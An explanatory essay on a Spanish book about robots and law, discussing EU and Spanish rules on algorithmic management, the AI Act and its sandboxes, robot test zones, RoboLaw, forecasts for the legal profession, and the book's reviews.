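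In 2021 Spain added a collective right to information about algorithms at work. Under Article 64 of the Workers' Statute, a company must tell its works council the parameters, rules and instructions behind any algorithm that affects working conditions, hiring or continued employment, though the council cannot veto the algorithm. An employer who dismisses someone for misconduct must also state the facts in writing, so a dismissal letter that cites only a low score from the system would be weak.

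The AI Act classifies systems that recruit, evaluate or dismiss workers as high-risk and requires human oversight of them. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest.

The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive addresses the question about dismissal most directly, though only for people who work through digital platforms. It covers online tasks as well as deliveries, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Suppose Diego enters opening hours for a platform, a client rejects a batch of his work, and his approval score falls below the platform's minimum. The software may flag his account, but a person must decide whether to close it. The platform must give him written reasons, and he can ask it to review the decision.

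Human review gives Diego little more protection than the software alone if one employee confirms 400 closures in a morning. That employee is in much the same position as the officer with forty targets. The directive tries to prevent this by requiring platforms to have enough supervisors with the training and authority to override the system, and by protecting those supervisors from dismissal for doing so.

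## Advice to legislators and lawyers, and the book's reception

The premise of chapter eleven is that technology is always ahead of the law, which López Jiménez illustrates with the first Ford cars. No legislator a century ago could have imagined that a car would drive itself, but today's legislators know about driverless cars and will have to regulate them.

The EU's AI Act partly supports the premise. The Commission's April 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and legislators added a chapter on such models before adopting the Act in 2024. But "always" is too strong, because Germany passed its act on autonomous driving in 2021, before any company there was carrying paying passengers without a driver.

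In chapter twelve, Sánchez del Campo proposes holding more open forums where experts give their views and legislators take them into account. The European Commission tried something similar in 2018, when it appointed 52 experts to write ethical guidelines for AI and invited public comments on their draft. One of the experts, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, later complained that industry had dominated the group and that the group had dropped the absolute prohibitions he had helped to draft. An open forum can still favour those who can more easily afford to send someone to every session, such as a robot manufacturer, over someone like Carmen.

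Santos González would give lawyers a larger role. She thinks statutes, drafted with jurists' advice, should set the ethical principles for robots, and that engineers should not decide them alone. She also wants scientists, businesses, governments and the public to take part in the decisions.

### RoboLaw

Chapter twelve also describes RoboLaw, a project the EU funded from 2012 to 2014. Erica Palmerini, a private-law scholar at the Sant'Anna School in Pisa, coordinated the project. Its final guidelines, from September 2014, were meant to help European and national regulators legislate on robots.

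The project examined driverless cars, surgical robots, prostheses and care robots separately to find where existing law failed in each case, rather than drafting a single code for all robots. This makes sense because the people at risk are in different positions. For example, a patient can ask about a surgical robot before agreeing to an operation, but a pedestrian has not agreed to the risk from a driverless car.

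López Jiménez says that the RoboLaw report focuses on driverless cars, improvements to the human body and robot surgeons, but he doesn't say which of its recommendations Sánchez del Campo adopts. The case-by-case method fits awkwardly with Sánchez del Campo's suggestion in chapter two that robots should have some rights and obligations, unless he meant only certain robots. A general legal status for robots would put a car and a surgical arm in the same category, though they raise quite different problems.

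He returned to the subject in "Europa quiere regular a los robots" ("Europe Wants to Regulate Robots"), published in the legal newspaper *Diario La Ley* on 28 February 2017, twelve days after the European Parliament's resolution on robots. Núñez Zorrilla cites the article for the aims of the European work, which were to report in detail on the ethical and legal questions and to offer principles to guide legislators. López Jiménez describes RoboLaw's purpose in almost the same words. Sánchez del Campo may have seen the Parliament's initiative as a continuation of RoboLaw, or he may have reused a passage from his book.

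### Test zones

The book's most concrete proposal is the *zona franca*, a term that usually means a duty-free area such as a free port. Following Palmerini, Sánchez del Campo recommends areas like those in Japan and South Korea, where developers could test robots in real-world conditions without breaking the law or asking local authorities for special permits.

Suppose a company wants to test a delivery robot on pavements. Outside a zone, it might need the consent of the city council and the traffic authority, and either could refuse because no rule mentions such a machine. To create a zone, the government marks out a district and lists the rules it suspends or relaxes there. The company can then test its robot among real pedestrians, dogs and parked bicycles. The government learns which of the suspended rules were useful, and can restore them and repeal the rest.

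Santos González writes that the Japanese government approved its special zones, called *Tokku*, in 2004, but Yueh-Hsuan Weng and colleagues (2015) date the first one, in Fukuoka prefecture, to 2003. Between 2004 and 2007, researchers from Waseda University tested two-legged humanoid robots on public roads there. They seem to have still needed a police permit to use the road, though the zone made it easier to get, so the Japanese model was probably stricter than the one in the book.

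With a test zone, the public gives up the check before each test. A permit officer can refuse a particular robot on a particular street, whereas any robot that meets a zone's general conditions can be tested there. Residents bear the extra risk, and most of them never agreed to it. Spain already had an alternative when the book came out. In November 2015, its traffic authority issued an instruction that let companies test automated cars on open roads, with an authorisation for each trial. This is slower for companies, but it requires someone to examine each vehicle.

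A zone also provides less evidence of safety than one might expect. Suppose 20 robots each work eight hours a day for 250 days, a total of 40,000 hours, and nobody is seriously hurt. By a standard rule of thumb, after *n* hours without an accident one can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below 3/*n* per hour, which here is about one serious accident in 13,300 hours. If the company then put 10,000 robots on the country's pavements for the same hours each, they would run for 20 million hours a year, and the clean record would be compatible with as many as 1,500 serious accidents a year. A zone is good at exposing common failures, such as a robot that cannot climb a kerb, but regulators need to keep collecting data after the robots go on sale to detect rare ones.

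The European Parliament took up the idea in its 2017 resolution, which asked the Commission for common criteria for choosing areas where member states would permit experiments with robots. The EU later put more effort into a different instrument.

### The AI Act's sandboxes

The AI Act requires every member state to set up or join a regulatory sandbox. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026) describes a sandbox as a controlled framework in which a company develops or tests an innovative AI system under a regulator's supervision, for a limited time and according to an agreed plan. The test may take place in real conditions. The idea came from British financial regulation in 2016, the year Sánchez del Campo's book was published.

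The resemblance to his zones is fairly loose. His zones are places that appeal because some rules do not apply there, whereas a company in a sandbox works with a regulator and mainly gets advice on how to comply. Hidalgo (2026), who directs AI policy at the Spanish digital-business association Adigital, insists in *Qué es un 'sandbox', la infraestructura que Europa necesita* that a sandbox does not relax the rules. That is nearly right, except that Article 57 of the Act spares participants administrative fines for breaching the Act if they follow the plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith. They must still compensate anyone they harm.

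Spain's sandbox shows how far the instrument has changed from the book's idea. In April 2025 the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública (2025) provisionally selected 12 high-risk AI systems. According to SEDIA, the state secretariat that organised the programme, it would last 12 or 13 months. Participants would first put the Act's requirements into practice, then enter a second stage. They could withdraw at any point, and those who finished would receive a certificate and an evaluation report. In June 2026 the government announced the programme's end in *Government successfully concludes Europe’s first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026).

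The 12 companies were practising for the Act's duties for high-risk systems, which did not yet apply during those months. In December 2025, AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, published technical guides that draw on the exercise. Other companies can use these guides until official standards exist.

Most other governments are well behind. Only one of the 27 EU member states had a working sandbox when the EU's institutions agreed in May 2026 to postpone the deadline for national sandboxes, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026). The Council of the EU's statement *Artificial Intelligence* (29 June 2026) confirms that the deadline moved from August 2026 to 2 August 2027. The regulation that moved it also settles the delay that the Commission had proposed for high-risk systems. Duties for those systems now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028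 for AI built into products. esRadio's *La Aesia recibe en La Coruña a delegaciones de Polonia y Lituania* (2026) reports that Polish and Lithuanian officials visited AESIA in La Coruña in September 2026 for advice on applying the Act.

Money and staff may be a bigger obstacle than the deadline. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, identifies difficulties for member states in building capacity, coordinating with each other and attracting companies. Marcelin adds that companies might choose the country with the least demanding sandbox. A sandbox that takes 12 systems a year can help only a small share of the companies that will have to comply, so the published guides are more important than the places in the sandbox.

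For robots, the EU's Testing and Experimentation Facilities are closer to what Sánchez del Campo had in mind. *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes them as large sites where companies can try AI products in real-world environments. But the facilities do not in themselves exempt anyone from the law.

### Two decades against two centuries

In chapter thirteen, Sánchez del Campo writes that the legal sector will probably change more in the next two decades than in the last two centuries. The British legal scholar Richard Susskind had made almost the same prediction in *Tomorrow's Lawyers* (2013). Susskind may have influenced him, since the chapter says that legal innovation originated mainly in the United States and the United Kingdom.

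Two centuries is a demanding standard in Spain. In 1816 the Inquisition was still operating there. The country didn't have a civil code until 1889, and the first woman joined a Spanish bar association in 1922.

Half of the forecast's period has now passed, and most of the visible change came late in that half. In January 2018, Fernando Vives, then executive president of the law firm Garrigues, told Expansión (2018) that automating the way firms are run would shape the sector in the medium term. The newspaper noted that countless reports predicted robots would replace lawyers, and that as many concluded the opposite.

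The use of AI in Spanish legal work grew faster after ChatGPT appeared. Cuatrecasas, another of Spain's largest firms, announced in 2023 that it was introducing Harvey, an AI system for legal work. That December, a Spanish decree-law provided for court software that drafts decisions, although a draft has no effect until the competent judge or official validates it. In 2024 the Constitutional Court reprimanded a lawyer whose appeal contained 19 invented quotations from its own judgments. He blamed a database, but the court replied that he had to check the text whatever tool had produced it.

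By 2026, the profession's own publications treated AI as an ordinary tool. Aranzadi LA LEY's *Innovación & tendencias* (2026), a report on trends in the Spanish legal sector, includes articles on the move from individual prompts to AI agents, on AI as a junior lawyer's "strategic copilot" and on the "lawyer in the loop". The report shows what the profession is discussing, but because it comes from a company that sells to lawyers, it is weak evidence of how many of them have changed their habits.

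Sánchez del Campo's forecast has a good chance of coming true well before 2036 if it is judged by the daily work of research and drafting, which has changed a great deal in four years. Legal institutions, however, have hardly changed. A litigant still needs a qualified lawyer in most civil cases, a judge still signs the decision, and the lawyer is still responsible for the brief. For the forecast to hold for institutions too, the next ten years would have to change them more than the whole codification of Spanish law did, which seems unlikely.

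Darío López Rincón expected less disruption. In his chapter of *Derecho de los Robots*, he wrote that the legal profession was the hardest of all to replace, according to Caballero Trenado's *Reseña* (2019). That now looks doubtful for junior lawyers, who have traditionally spent much of their time on research and first drafts, which language models produce quickly.

López Jiménez's account of the chapter also contains advice to lawyers, though it is not entirely clear how much of it is his own. Lawyers should get out of the strictly legal world and talk to physicists, engineers, doctors, philosophers and economists. They should also leave their comfort zone, be more creative and work on their personal brand and online reputation.

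The advice about other professions is sound, since Carmen's lawyer would need a doctor as well as an engineer. A personal brand mostly helps the lawyer. Sánchez del Campo's own career fits the advice reasonably well. He spent more than 20 years as an in-house lawyer, and by 2020 he was at Garrigues, coordinating its work with startups and with companies' innovation departments, according to Iberian Lawyer's *La mano derecha de las firmas* (2020).

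### Reviews and citations

López Jiménez's review is warm and contains no substantial criticism. He says that the book captivates the reader from the start, combines simple writing with rigour, and proves that law need not be tedious. The clarity he praises is easy to believe, since the book's examples are easy to follow even in summary, but the rigour is harder to assess because the review reports many of Sánchez del Campo's questions and few of his arguments for the answers. Web searches turned up no other review of the book, and no interview or launch report.

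Núñez Zorrilla cites the book in her 2018 article and in a 2019 work, which refers to pages 77 to 79 and 93 on social robots and children. She evidently found it useful, even though she opposes legal personality for robots.

Caballero Trenado, reviewing *Derecho de los Robots*, calls it the first monograph of its kind in Spanish. Barrio Andrés edited the book, and its first edition came out in March 2018, two years after *Reflexiones de un replicante legal*. If "of its kind" means a book about robots and the law, the claim is wrong, because Sánchez del Campo had already covered liability, criminal law, work and the legal profession, all of which have chapters in the later book.

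The claim is easier to defend if it refers to the later book's ambition. *Derecho de los Robots* has ten chapters by specialists, including one on tax and one on healthcare, and it argues that robots' physical bodies, unpredictability and social impact justify a separate branch of law. Consorseguros' *Robotics and the law* likewise describes the book's goal as creating a new legal discipline. Nothing in López Jiménez's account suggests that Sánchez del Campo wanted to found a discipline, and much of his book is not about robots. Even then, "first" would need to be checked against other books from the same year, such as the 117-page *Los robots y el Derecho* (2018).
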